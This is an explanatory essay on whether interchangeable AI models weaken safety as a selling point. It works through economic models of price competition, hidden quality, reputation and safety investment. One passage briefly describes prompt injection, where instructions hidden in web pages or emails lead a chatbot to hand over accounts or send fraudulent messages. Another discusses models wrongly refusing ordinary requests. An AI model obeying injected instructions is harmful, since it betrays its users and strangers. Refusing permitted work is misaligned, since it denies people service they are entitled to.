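# Do interchangeable AI models weaken safety as a selling point?

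## What it means for models to be interchangeable and for safety to be a selling point

Companies that develop AI models sell access to them, and some, including Anthropic, have argued that safety helps win customers. Suppose a travel agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about bookings. Three developers each offer it a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to hold conversations and follow written instructions. The models do the job about equally well, at about the same price. One has stricter safeguards. It declines more kinds of request, and its developer tested it for longer before release and monitors how customers use it.

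Those safeguards may help the sale, hurt it, or make no difference. The agency may like them because a chatbot that invents a refund policy costs it money and embarrasses it. It may dislike them because a cautious chatbot could refuse to answer a traveler's ordinary question about carrying medicine across a border. Or it may be indifferent because much of the harm they prevent would happen to other people.

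### Substitutes and price

Commoditization is the process by which rival products become close enough substitutes that buyers choose mainly on price, as they do with corn and crude oil. *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025) describes two ways this could happen to AI models. Models that anyone can download could catch up with those that companies keep to themselves, or rival firms could keep matching each other's advances. In either case, no developer could hold a lead in performance for long. Some analysts think AI models have already reached this point.

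Products can be interchangeable to different degrees. The travel agency example comes from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of competing businesses that all use the same AI provider. Tsoy represents the similarity of the businesses' products as a number between 0 and 1, and competition intensifies as the number rises. The same scale could describe the AI models themselves, and most real products would fall somewhere in the middle.

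Two products can also be identical to a customer before a purchase but different after it because of switching costs, which are the money, time, data or habits a customer loses by changing provider. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces these costs to any investment that a customer makes in one seller and would have to repeat with another. Examples include closing a bank account, learning a new software package and giving up airline loyalty points. For the travel agency, the investment might be months of work on instructions tailored to one model. Klemperer explains that sellers then have reason to offer bargains to new customers and raise prices once those customers are locked in. A customer can limit this by multihoming, which means using several providers' models at once. An agency that multihomes can move its work between models request by request, so a developer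 with strict safeguards could lose most of the agency's business without the agency canceling a contract.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand worked out in 1883 what happens when products are identical and switching is free. Suppose two developers, North and South, sell the same model. Each spends $2 to process one more batch of text (economists call this the marginal cost), and customers want 1,000 batches a day. If both charge $5, they split the market and each earns $3 on 500 batches, or $1,500 a day. If North cuts its price to $4.90, every customer moves to North, which earns $2.90 on 1,000 batches, or $2,900 a day. South then earns nothing, so it cuts its price to $4.80. Each has the same reason to undercut the other at any price above cost. Even at $2.10, where each earns only $50 a day, a seller that cuts its price by one cent wins the whole market and earns $90. The cutting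 stops at $2, because a seller would lose money on each batch at any lower price. If either seller then charges more, it loses all its customers.

A price of $2 covers only the cost of running the model, leaving nothing for one-time costs such as training it or testing it before release.

Bertrand's result is an extreme case that requires sellers with equal costs, each able to serve the entire market, and buyers who notice and act on every price change. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's older theory, which Tsoy uses, sellers choose how much to produce and let the price adjust. When there are only a few sellers, they keep some profit. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur grant that firms easily avoid Bertrand's result in practice, but argue that selling inference (running a trained model to produce output) comes unusually close to his conditions.

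### When a safeguard changes the price

Suppose North now adds a safeguard that raises its cost from $2 to $2.20 a batch. If customers see no value in the safeguard, South can charge $2.10 and take them all. If customers think it is worth 50 cents a batch, they would rather pay North $2.49 for the safer product than pay South $2 for the plain one, and South cannot charge less than $2 without losing money. North then earns 29 cents a batch, where it used to earn nothing. The two cases differ only in what customers would pay for the safeguard.

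Economists call products vertically differentiated when all buyers would rank them the same way at equal prices. For example, a model that makes fewer factual errors is better for everyone. Products are horizontally differentiated when the ranking depends on taste, as when some people want a chatty assistant and others a terse one. These tastes can be strong. Narayanan and Kapur recall that OpenAI brought back an older model, GPT-4o, after users attached to its manner protested at losing it. Both kinds of difference let a seller charge more than cost, but a seller who relies on taste can expect to keep only the buyers who share that taste.

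Safety is only partly vertical. Some safeguards improve a model for every customer, such as those that make it less likely to leak a customer's files. But safeguards can also cause false refusals, in which they block or degrade a legitimate request, and how much these hurt depends on the buyer's work. A school may welcome a model that will not discuss how to break into computers. A firm that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses asks about little else, so the strictest of the three models may be the worst for that firm.

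### Who benefits from a safeguard

Buyer-facing safety is safety that benefits the paying customer. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice when a traveler asks about the terms for canceling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. A model that avoids this is worth money to the agency. Another example is a model that keeps the agency's business records out of conversations with strangers.

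Third-party safety benefits people outside the sale. A model that refuses to write software for an attack on a hospital protects the hospital and its patients, who are not party to the contract between the developer and the travel agency. Safeguards against weapons development are another example. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The travel agency benefits from such a safeguard only as any member of the public does, and just as much if another customer pays for it.

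Some safeguards protect both the customer and third parties. One is resistance to prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or an email for a model to read. A chatbot that follows these instructions might hand over the agency's accounts and also send fraudulent messages to strangers. Another safeguard is account monitoring. If a thief steals the agency's access key and uses the model to plan a break-in elsewhere, a developer who notices spares the agency a large bill and may also prevent the break-in.

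Law and publicity partly determine which harms the buyer bears. The travelers whose passport numbers leak are outsiders to the sale between the agency and the developer. But if a court can fine the agency for the leak, or a newspaper can shame it, the leak hurts the agency too, and the agency has a reason to pay for prevention.

Even when a safeguard benefits the buyer, the developer may not collect its full value. In Tsoy's main model, only the businesses that use the AI bear the cost of accidents, and the provider gains from safety through the fees it negotiates with them. Those fees pass on only part of the benefit, so the provider may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. Tsoy restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so this shortfall arises in the kind of safety customers have most reason to want.

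### What a buyer can check

Buyers won't pay extra for a quality they cannot detect unless they trust the seller. Economists sort qualities by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge search qualities before they buy. The agency can read in the contract whether the developer may train on its data, and in a short trial it can see whether the chatbot refuses a few typical questions. Buyers can judge experience qualities only through use. After three months, the agency will know how often the chatbot frustrated travelers or misquoted a fare. Buyers cannot judge credence qualities even after use. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973).

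A repair is the standard example of a credence good, because a driver whose car runs again does not know whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study of seven major operations in which the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family, presumably because doctors are harder to fool. They say a seller can cheat by providing too little treatment, providing too much, or charging for work it never did. An AI developer could cheat in the last way by advertising months of safety testing and doing only a few weeks.

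Much of third-party safety is a credence quality. The agency will almost certainly never ask its chatbot for help with a weapon, so it can't learn how the model would respond, even from years of satisfactory use. If no attack happens, no one can tell whether the safeguard stopped one or nobody tried. Some buyer-facing safety is just as hard to check. For example, buyers can't see whether a developer keeps its promise to delete old conversations.

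Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars ("lemons" are bad ones) to show that hidden quality can prevent sales that would benefit both sides. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could leave both sides better off. But only the owners know which cars are good. At a price of 1, owners of cars better than 1 keep them. The cars on offer then have an average quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.8, the better of the remaining cars leave the market, the average falls to 0.4, and buyers value that at 0.6. At any price *p*, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which buyers value at only ¾*p*, so no car sells.

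The owners in this story are stuck with the cars they have, whereas a developer chooses how safe to make a model. Suppose customers cannot tell which of many sellers really have the safeguard that costs 20 cents and is worth 50 cents to customers. If half do, a customer will pay at most 25 cents extra to any seller who claims to have it. An honest seller keeps 5 cents of this after paying for the safeguard, while a dishonest one keeps all 25. Honest sellers therefore have a reason to drop the safeguard, and once fewer than 40 percent of sellers have it, the extra payment no longer covers its cost. Akerlof makes the general point that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers and only slightly to the one who provided it.

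Akerlof also lists institutions that counteract the problem, among them guarantees, professional licenses and brand names. A brand works because disappointed customers can punish it by not coming back, but they can do this only if they discover that the product was bad. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model of credence goods, competition can keep sellers honest under a few conditions, one of which is that customers can verify what the seller did or the law makes the seller liable for inadequate work. For AI, outside inspection of a developer's tests might meet that condition. However, inspection would not by itself give the travel agency a reason to pay for protection that benefits strangers, even if it told the agency exactly how much they benefit.

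In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave participants tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and let them delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about individual systems, participants used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. When shown both, participants avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and gave up about a fifth of what they could have earned. Labels evidently help people avoid bad products, but bad choices here reduced participants' own earnings, so the experiment leaves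 open whether anyone would act on a label that described the risk to others.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The developer of a hosted model stays involved after the sale, because the model runs on computers that the developer controls and customers reach it over the internet. The developer can filter requests and answers, check who is opening an account and cut off a customer who misuses the service. These provider-side safeguards work only while the model stays with the provider.

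Other models are open-weight, which in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) means that anyone is free to download their weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. The travel agency could run such a model on its own or rented machines, where the developer could not see how it was used and a user with some skill could remove protections built into the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists good reasons to want open-weight models, including that they spread power more widely and are easier for safety researchers to study. They give the agency a fourth option alongside the three developers' offers, but anyone who wants to misuse AI can choose it too. Kannegieter concludes that if people can get similar performance elsewhere, one company's restrictions do much less to limit what people do with AI.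 A safeguard might therefore sell well but protect few outsiders.

### Three views

People disagree about how interchangeable models affect safety. Some expect safety to become unaffordable, because price competition removes the profit that funds safeguards and careful developers lose customers to cheaper rivals. Others expect safety to become more valuable, because buyers who see no difference in ability or price will choose the developer they trust. A third group thinks buyers will pay for safety that protects them but not for safety that protects other people.

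## The view that commoditization makes safety unaffordable

Four independent arguments support the view that developers of interchangeable models cannot afford safety. Price competition may leave them no money for it. Customers may leave for a rival if a safeguard slows or annoys them. A developer that barely covers its costs may gain by secretly cutting quality. And new companies may escape the scrutiny that keeps established ones careful.

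### Thin margins

Safety research and pre-release testing are mostly fixed costs. A developer pays about the same for them whether it sells a thousand batches of text or a billion. In Bertrand's model, the price falls to the cost of producing one more batch, which leaves nothing to cover them.

Narayanan and Kapur expect prices to fall toward that level for companies that sell only model output. Investment in AI infrastructure is projected to reach $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. To earn that back over five years at a net margin of 5 percent, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year, and the higher figure is about a quarter of today's world output. They cite precedents including the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and about $2 trillion in market value disappeared. A company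 under that financial pressure would look for costs to cut, and customers might not notice for years if it cut safety testing.

But prices that cover only running costs would not pay for training either. Some developers would quit, and the rest could then charge more, as they would have to in order to keep training new models. Whether they could also afford safety work would depend on whether their rivals paid for it too, because a company that pays only for training can survive at a lower price than one that pays for both. The argument is therefore strongest if safety work is a large part of a developer's fixed costs.

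Developers can also cover the shortfall for a while with other money, since investors may accept losses and a company with other profitable businesses can subsidize its models. Narayanan and Kapur themselves expect developers to escape thin margins by selling products built on their models, such as coding assistants and AI agents that work alongside a customer's staff, which are harder to replace. Those profits could pay for safety work, though developers wouldn't have to spend them that way.

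### Safeguards that drive customers away

Costs hurt a careful developer when its rivals avoid them. When North added a safeguard that cost 20 cents a batch and customers did not value, South took the whole market. If a law had required both companies to add it, both would have charged $2.20 and neither would have lost customers to the other.

False refusals can be much more expensive than the safeguard itself. Suppose North's safeguard wrongly blocks one request in a batch of 100, and an employee of the travel agency spends two minutes rewording it, at a cost of $1 in wages. To make up for this, North would have to charge $1 per batch, compared with South's $2. Each batch costs North $2.20 with the safeguard, so it would lose $1.20 per batch. A 1 percent error rate is this expensive because the employee's time costs far more than the model's output.

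Safety training can also make a model less useful in general. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives the example of a model that hedges too much after its developer has trained it to follow users' intentions more closely. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Testing also takes time. If rivals need six months to catch up, and a developer can charge a high price only until then, two more months of testing use up a third of the profitable period.

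Narayanan and Kapur note that routing tools, which let a customer's software use any provider through one connection, have removed most of the work of switching. But these tools can also limit North's losses. If the agency's software automatically sends each blocked request to South, no employee wastes any time, and North loses one request in 100 instead of the whole account. The software would also send South any request that North was right to refuse, so North's safeguard would protect the public less.

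### The temptation to cut hidden quality

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a seller will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. They assumed that if a seller cheats one customer, every customer finds out and stops paying that seller for high quality. Even so, sellers always cheat when the price only just covers the cost of honest production. An honest seller makes no profit at that price, so it has nothing to lose when its customers leave, while a cheat makes one round of profit. Customers expect this and refuse to pay for quality they cannot check, so nobody supplies it.

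A seller will stay honest only if the price is high enough that the seller's future profits are worth more than the gain from cheating once. Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980) derives the lowest such price. The final version appeared in 1983 as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*.

Suppose that a batch from a properly tested model costs c_H to supply, a batch from a poorly tested one costs c_L, and customers discover the difference after one period. Let *r* be the interest rate over that period. A seller that charges *p* and skips the testing earns *p* − c_L once and then leaves the market. An honest seller earns *p* − c_H now and again in every later period. Since $1 in every future period is worth $1/*r* today, its profits are worth (1 + 1/*r*)(*p* − c_H) in total. Honesty pays if

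(1 + 1/*r*)(*p* − c_H) ≥ *p* − c_L.

Multiplying both sides by *r* and rearranging gives

*p* ≥ c_H + *r*(c_H − c_L).

The last term, *r*(c_H − c_L), is the smallest quality premium that deters the seller from cutting quality. A quality premium is the part of the price above production cost that the seller would lose if caught.

Suppose a high-quality batch costs $1.00 to make (c_H) and a low-quality batch costs $0.80 (c_L). If the interest rate per period, *r*, is 0.1, the price must be at least $1.02 for honesty to be as profitable as cheating. At that price, an honest seller earns 2 cents a batch, and its present and future profits are worth 22 cents. A cheat also makes 22 cents, by selling a batch that cost 80 cents once for $1.02. If *r* is 1, the price must be at least $1.20. Bertrand competition pushes the price down to $1.00, where an honest seller makes nothing and a cheat makes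 20 cents.

At a yearly interest rate of 10 percent, *r* is 0.1 if customers need one year to discover the cheating and about 1 if they need seven. Shapiro shows that a low chance of discovery has the same effect as slow discovery. If customers have a one-in-ten chance of noticing each year, the required premium is ten times as large, which again makes the price $1.20. Shapiro's example of a quality that is hard to detect even after purchase is a safety feature. As the chance of discovery approaches zero, the required price rises without limit, so no premium could stop a seller from skipping a test if nobody would ever find out.

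The formula also assumes that customers leave once they discover the cheating. A travel agency, for example, might stay with a developer that had skipped its tests for weapons misuse.

Regulation can reduce the premium by raising the lowest quality that a seller may offer. If the law required testing that raised c_L to 95 cents, the required price at *r* = 1 would fall from $1.20 to $1.05. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models, but that most such measures remain voluntary. A developer can weaken a voluntary plan, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

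A seller's prospects also affect its incentive to be honest. Klein and Leffler point out that no price premium can keep a seller honest if customers know when it will close, because it has no reason to be honest in its last period. Customers will then pay only for low quality in that period, which removes the reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the present. A developer close to running out of money may face a similar temptation. Expected growth strengthens the incentive to be honest because it raises future profits relative to the gain from cheating today. The AI market is growing fast, so this should help, provided that developers earn some profit on each sale.

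### How a premium can survive free entry

Klein and Leffler argue that new sellers attracted by the premium cannot compete it away by charging less, because buyers who know the costs take a price below $1.02 as a sign that the seller plans to cheat. Companies compete instead by spending money that they could not recover if they lost their reputation, for example on a logo, an expensive sign or advertising.

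Suppose a company sells a million batches a year with a premium of 2 cents each. At an interest rate of 10 percent, this income of $20,000 a year is worth $200,000. Companies therefore keep entering the market and spending on their brands until each has sunk about $200,000. The premium then earns them only an ordinary 10 percent return, so no other company has a reason to enter. But if one of them cheated, it would save 20 cents on each of a million batches, or $200,000, and lose a brand worth the same amount, much as a borrower who defaults loses collateral.

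In Shapiro's version, the investment is the loss a newcomer takes while it is still unknown. It has to charge 80 cents for a product that costs $1.00 to make until it earns a reputation. The 2-cent premium it charges later is a 10 percent return on the 20 cents it lost.

This is the main reply to the argument about hidden quality, since it shows how sellers in a competitive market with no excess profits can still pay for quality that buyers cannot see. Klein and Leffler add that equipment a company cannot resell can also serve as collateral. A developer's spending on training works as collateral only if the model earns more than its running costs, which it does not at Bertrand prices. The reply therefore depends on buyers distrusting low prices enough to keep prices from falling that far.

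### When rivals undercut the premium

Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, argues that sensible buyers would often accept a lower price. A seller that cheats saves 20 cents a batch whatever it charges today, so whether it stays honest depends on what it expects to earn later. Suppose every seller charges $1.02, and North offers $1.01 for one year. If many of the customers it wins will stay when the price goes back up, North still expects enough future profit to stay honest. Customers can see this, so they switch. South has the same reason to offer a discount. Sellers would also undercut any price above $1.02, and they would cheat at any lasting price below it. Kranton concludes that under these conditions there is no stable outcome with high quality.

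Shapiro avoids this problem by assuming that buyers expect low quality from any newcomer that charges less. Kranton objects that such buyers are not fully rational, and quotes Shapiro admitting this.

Kranton's result holds only if a discount wins enough present and future customers to make up for the lost revenue, and does not increase the seller's largest possible market share by a greater proportion than its average share. The second condition matters because a seller with unusually many customers this year, most of whom will leave next year, profits most by cheating them now. If North's discount attracted only customers who would soon leave, they would have good reason not to buy from it.

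The same reasoning changes the price needed to keep a seller honest. Kranton multiplies Shapiro's premium by the seller's largest possible market share divided by its average share. If North serves a quarter of the market on average but could serve half in a good year, the premium doubles, and the required price is $1.04 at *r* = 0.1 or $1.40 at *r* = 1. Switching costs bring the ratio closer to 1 because the same customers keep coming back, so low switching costs increase the premium a developer needs. They can also protect that premium from discounting, since customers who switch freely may not stay with the discounter. Undercutting is most tempting when customers are easy to win but unlikely to leave, which may describe a developer that sells cheap access now and hopes to lock customers in with its products later.

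Kranton assumes that sellers do not respond to one another's past prices. If sellers could punish a discount with a price war, they might keep prices high. Kranton also suggests that guilds and professional associations once helped quality by limiting competition. The law may prohibit such limits. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that competition would lead to unsafe construction. AI companies that agreed on high prices to fund safety would probably face the same legal objection.

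The evidence from other markets is thin and mixed. Kranton cites one study in which advertising lowered both the price and the quality of optometrists' services, but another in which competition made routine legal services in Britain cheaper and their customers more satisfied. The economist Johannes Hörner also reached the opposite theoretical result, that customers' freedom to leave gives sellers a reason to maintain quality.

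### New companies under less scrutiny

Reporters and regulators notice a large company's failures but may miss a small company's. Some rules also apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power. Jagadeesan and colleagues built a mathematical model of how these differences could help newcomers. In their model, an established company and an entrant each train a simple statistical model on a set of examples, choosing what share will teach the most useful answers and what share the safest ones. The two kinds of answer differ, so more safety means less usefulness. All customers choose the more useful model, but the established company must meet a stricter safety standard to protect its reputation.

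More data cannot remove this handicap, because the established company is still training its model to compromise between usefulness and safety. Even with unlimited data, its model can become only so useful, and an entrant with no safety standard to meet can reach the same usefulness with limited data.

If the established company's data are also limited, the amount of data the entrant needs depends on how much the established company has. When the established company has little, the entrant needs about as much. When it has more, the amount the entrant needs grows as the 0.75 power of the established company's data, so if the established company collects 16 times as much, the entrant needs only 8 times as much. Beyond a certain point, the amount the entrant needs stops growing. The 0.75 is based on a published estimate of how quickly language models improve with data.

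The entrant's advantage shrinks if it must meet a safety standard of its own. The standards create a gap between how useful the two models could become with unlimited data. Halving this gap means the entrant needs nearly 8 times as much data while the gap is large, and about 15 times as much once it is smaller. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that stricter scrutiny of dominant companies encourages competition but can also cause a race to the bottom on safety.

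Jagadeesan and colleagues model how a careless company could enter the market, but not whether it could survive there. If it grew, it would attract the scrutiny it had avoided. Their result also depends on safety conflicting with usefulness, and the more closely the two align, the more data an entrant needs. A developer gives careless rivals no opening by reducing its model's factual errors, but it might by making the model refuse dangerous requests. The argument therefore applies most clearly to safety measures that protect third parties, although Jagadeesan and colleagues expect a similar effect for privacy, which benefits customers.

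### The separate argument about an AI race

Another well-known argument that competition makes AI less safe relies on a different reason. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be very powerful and transformative. Each team wants to finish first and will skimp on precautions if that helps.

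In a simple example with invented numbers, two equal teams compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. If both test carefully, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 50. If one team skips its tests, its chance of winning rises to 60 percent, but if it wins there is a 5 percent risk that its AI fails disastrously and destroys the prize. Its expected payoff is then 0.6 × 0.95 × 100 = 57, while the careful team's falls to 40. The careful team can raise its expected payoff to 47.5 by skipping its tests too, but both teams are then worse off than if both had tested carefully.

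Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, more information about the other teams can also increase it. To see why enmity matters in the example, suppose a team is content for its rival to win and values that outcome at 80. If the rival is careful, testing carefully is now worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90, while skipping the tests is worth 57 + 0.4 × 80 = 89, so the team does better to test.

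In a race, developers are tempted to skip tests because winning is worth much more than losing. In a commodity market this difference is small, because rivals soon match every advance and nobody earns much from being first. Developers there cut corners because they earn so little on each sale. Higher profits could help in a commodity market by paying for a quality premium, but in a race they would increase the temptation to skip tests by making winning worth more.

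One company could still face both pressures if it sold its current models at thin margins while hoping that a later one would far surpass its rivals' models. Narayanan and Kapur consider such a leap highly implausible, but a developer that believes in it may take risks to get there first. Rushing a release to gain the lead would support the argument about a race, while cutting testing to match a rival's price would support the argument about commoditization.

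## The view that interchangeable models make safety worth more

People who hold this view think interchangeable models help careful developers, because buyers choose based on trust when rival models do the same work at the same price.

Suppose the travel agency thinks the better performance of South's model is worth $1 a batch and North's stronger safeguards are worth 50 cents a batch. At equal prices, it buys from South. If North then improves its model until South's performance lead is worth only 20 cents, the agency buys from North, although the safeguards haven't changed.

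Falling prices can have a similar effect. Suppose the agency pays $24,000 a year for a model, and a leak of its customers' passport numbers would cost it $500,000. A developer that cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 2 percent to 1 percent saves the agency an average of $5,000 a year, about a fifth of its bill. If competition halves the bill, a leak would still cost $500,000, so the same protection would be worth more than 40 percent of what the agency pays.

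Anthropic's founders have publicly made the commercial case for safety. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that the company's focus on safety was helping it win over big business. In WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, the company's president argues that no customer asks for a less safe product, and compares the situation to crash tests. The comparison fits the problem of hidden quality, because buyers can learn things about a car from a published crash test that they could not learn by driving it.

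In February, Fortune (2026) quoted her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as saying that Anthropic makes commercial pressure "even harder for ourselves" through its safety work. Both statements can be true, since a safeguard can attract customers and still cost more than they pay for it. In August, another Fortune article (2026) suggested that his repeated warnings about AI might be part of the problem.

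When models are equally capable, every other difference also matters more, such as speed, customer support or a pleasant manner. Safety decides the sale only if buyers can see it and care about it more than these. South could also copy North's safeguard, which would end North's advantage but leave every customer with the safer product.

### Being different on purpose

South may prefer not to copy. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, showed that two sellers can both earn more if one's product is clearly better than the other's. In their model, companies decide whether to enter a market, then choose the quality of their products, and set prices after seeing each other's quality. Prices come last because a company can change them at any time, while changing quality means changing how it makes the product. All buyers agree on which product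 is better, but richer buyers will pay more for the difference. The model assumes that production costs nothing.

Suppose buyers' incomes are spread evenly between $1,000 and $3,000, and a buyer's satisfaction is the product's quality times the money left after paying for it. The best possible quality is 2, and going without a product counts as a quality of 1. If North offers 2, Shaked and Sutton's formulas imply that South does best by offering 1.25. North then charges $625 and sells to the richest five-sixths of buyers, while South charges $200 and sells to the rest. If South raised its quality to 1.9, each would keep the same customers, but competition would push North's price down to $83 and South's to about $18. If South matched North's quality, both prices would fall to zero.

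This supports the idea that a developer can escape price competition by being safer than its rival, but it also implies that the rival has a reason to stay less safe. When the better product improves, both sellers earn more, so South would welcome a safety improvement at North and gain nothing by matching it. The market ends up with one safer product and one cheaper one.

The result changes when a third seller enters. When the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest, only two sellers can have paying customers. No seller wants to be the one without customers, so all three choose the highest quality and their prices fall to zero. Shaked and Sutton conclude that if entering costs anything, only two companies will enter. A wider range of incomes leaves room for more sellers, but Shaked and Sutton could not show that those sellers would still choose different qualities.

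Three developers that have already paid to enter would be worse off than this suggests. High quality is free in the economic model, but real safeguards cost money, which developers could not recover at a price of zero. The model also assumes that buyers see quality before they pay, so its result is more relevant to a contract term about data than to months of testing that no customer can observe.

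### Customers who can leave

When buyers can discover a quality only through use, the argument depends on what they do after a bad experience. Klein and Leffler assumed that customers can tell when a seller has cheated them. But even a carefully tested chatbot sometimes misquotes a fare, so a bad result may just be bad luck. Hörner (2002) studied such markets in *Reputation and Competition* and concluded that competition can keep sellers careful where a monopoly cannot.

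In Hörner's model, some sellers are always careless, and the others decide in each period whether to take care. Customers pay in advance and see only whether the result was good. Suppose a careful seller produces good results in 95 percent of months and a careless one in 76 percent. After 20 good months, a customer who at first thought the two types equally likely will be about 99 percent sure that the seller is careful. One bad month then lowers this only to about 95 percent.

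If a monopolist's customer pays according to how much it trusts the seller, the price hardly changes after a bad month, so the seller can save money by taking less care. The economist Bengt Holmström used this reasoning to argue that a single seller cannot keep up high effort forever, because the better its reputation, the less money it loses from each failure.

If rivals at the same price have had 21 good months in a row, the customer is more than 99 percent sure of them and 95 percent sure of its own seller, so it leaves. A competitive seller therefore loses the whole account after a drop in confidence too small to affect a monopolist's price.

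This is the best theoretical reason to think that interchangeable models help safety, because the argument works only if customers can leave freely. As sellers' records grow longer, one bad month changes customers' beliefs less. Eventually the change is too small to justify any fixed cost of switching, and Hörner says the result then no longer holds. Routing tools that make switching nearly free would keep the threat of customers leaving credible.

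A careful seller still needs to earn more than its costs. In the simplest version of the model, the long-run price includes Shapiro's quality premium divided by a measure of how much customers learn from results. This measure is the difference between the two success rates divided by the careful seller's rate. Here it is (95 − 76)/95, or 0.2, so the premium is five times Shapiro's, or 10 cents instead of 2 in the earlier example with *r* = 0.1. The premium has to be larger when customers learn less. Hörner expects competition to make little difference when customers are poorly informed and quality is costly and hard to control.

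In Hörner's version, as in Shapiro's, newcomers sell at a loss at first, but prices keep rising as a seller's record grows. A cheap newcomer is enough of a threat to keep an old seller careful, even without rivals that have equally long records. Hörner rules out undercutting much as Shapiro does, so Kranton's objection applies here too.

Customers this strict also punish careful sellers that have bad luck. In the example, a careful seller has only a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 months without a bad one, and one bad month is enough to drive it out. Hörner describes a milder version in which a seller's customers have different experiences in the same month and only the disappointed ones leave. That is closer to the market for AI models, where one agency's chatbot can fail while another's works well. In other outcomes, customers forgive a failure in return for a discount, but sellers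 then have less reason to take care.

### When a developer's customers compete with each other

Many of an AI developer's customers are downstream firms, which build their own products or services on its AI. Competition among these firms can create demand for safety, and Tsoy's model of the travel agencies shows how much. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that only the downstream firms bear the losses from accidents, so it mostly concerns buyer-facing safety.

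One provider serves *m* competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety data to collect for training its model. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee. Next, each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally the firms compete for customers by choosing how much to sell. The provider's share of the gain from each deal is its bargaining power, φ. If the gain is $100 and φ is 0.5, the provider receives $50 above its running costs.

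Tsoy writes a firm's cost per unit of output as

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* scales the accident costs that more data can reduce. The firm collects *k* units of safety data and the provider *n* units. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data help less than data about the firm's own work. The exponent β is how quickly accidents become rarer with more data. If β is 1, doubling the effective amount of data halves these accident costs.

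Let λ be the price of a unit of data to the firm, and A the profit it loses when its unit cost rises by 1. One more unit of data then saves the firm βbA/(k + n^ρ)^(β+1). It keeps collecting until this equals λ, which happens when the total, k + n^ρ, reaches

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

The provider's data count toward this target. If they already exceed it, the firm collects none.

Suppose two agencies offer moderately similar services (γ = 0.5 on Tsoy's measure of similarity) and β is 1. An agency that reduces its accident costs can sell more cheaply, and a quarter of what it gains comes from its rival's profits. The two agencies together gain only the other three-quarters, so safety is worth 4/3 as much to each agency as to the industry. The amount of safety data an agency aims for grows with the square root of that value, so each aims for about 15 percent more (√(4/3) ≈ 1.15) than would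 maximize the industry's profits.

That benchmark is low because it ignores travelers, who benefit when lower costs reduce prices. If their gains are included, the agencies' target is about 13 percent too low, even without counting any direct harm that accidents do to travelers. At the same γ, it would take at least eight agencies for their target to exceed the higher benchmark.

Adding competitors also lowers the target itself, because each agency sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. In this example, going from two agencies to eight lowers the target by about 28 percent. Tsoy's conclusion that downstream competition generally leads to more investment is therefore relative to the level that would be most profitable for the industry, and does not imply that a more crowded market is always safer.

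### Why the provider invests too little

The provider's safety data benefit every firm, but the provider receives only part of the benefit. Suppose there are 20 agencies, each with a target of 12 units, and a unit of data costs $1 whoever collects it. Let ρ be 0.5, so that *n* units from the provider count as √*n* units for each agency. The industry's total cost would be lowest if the provider collected 100 units, because each agency could then collect 10 fewer.

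If the provider charges a subscription and φ is 0.5, it receives only half of what the agencies save. Its best choice is

n_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ)) = (20 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 25,

where λ_p is its own price per unit of data. It therefore collects a quarter of the best amount. Halving its reward cuts its investment by three-quarters because the square root makes each additional unit less useful than the one before.

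The agencies make up the difference. The provider's 25 units count as 5 toward their target of 12, so each agency collects 7 more. If the provider had collected 100, each would have needed only 2 more. The agencies reach their target either way, so in this case the provider's reluctance doesn't make anyone less safe. But it wastes money, because the industry spends about $165 on data instead of $140.

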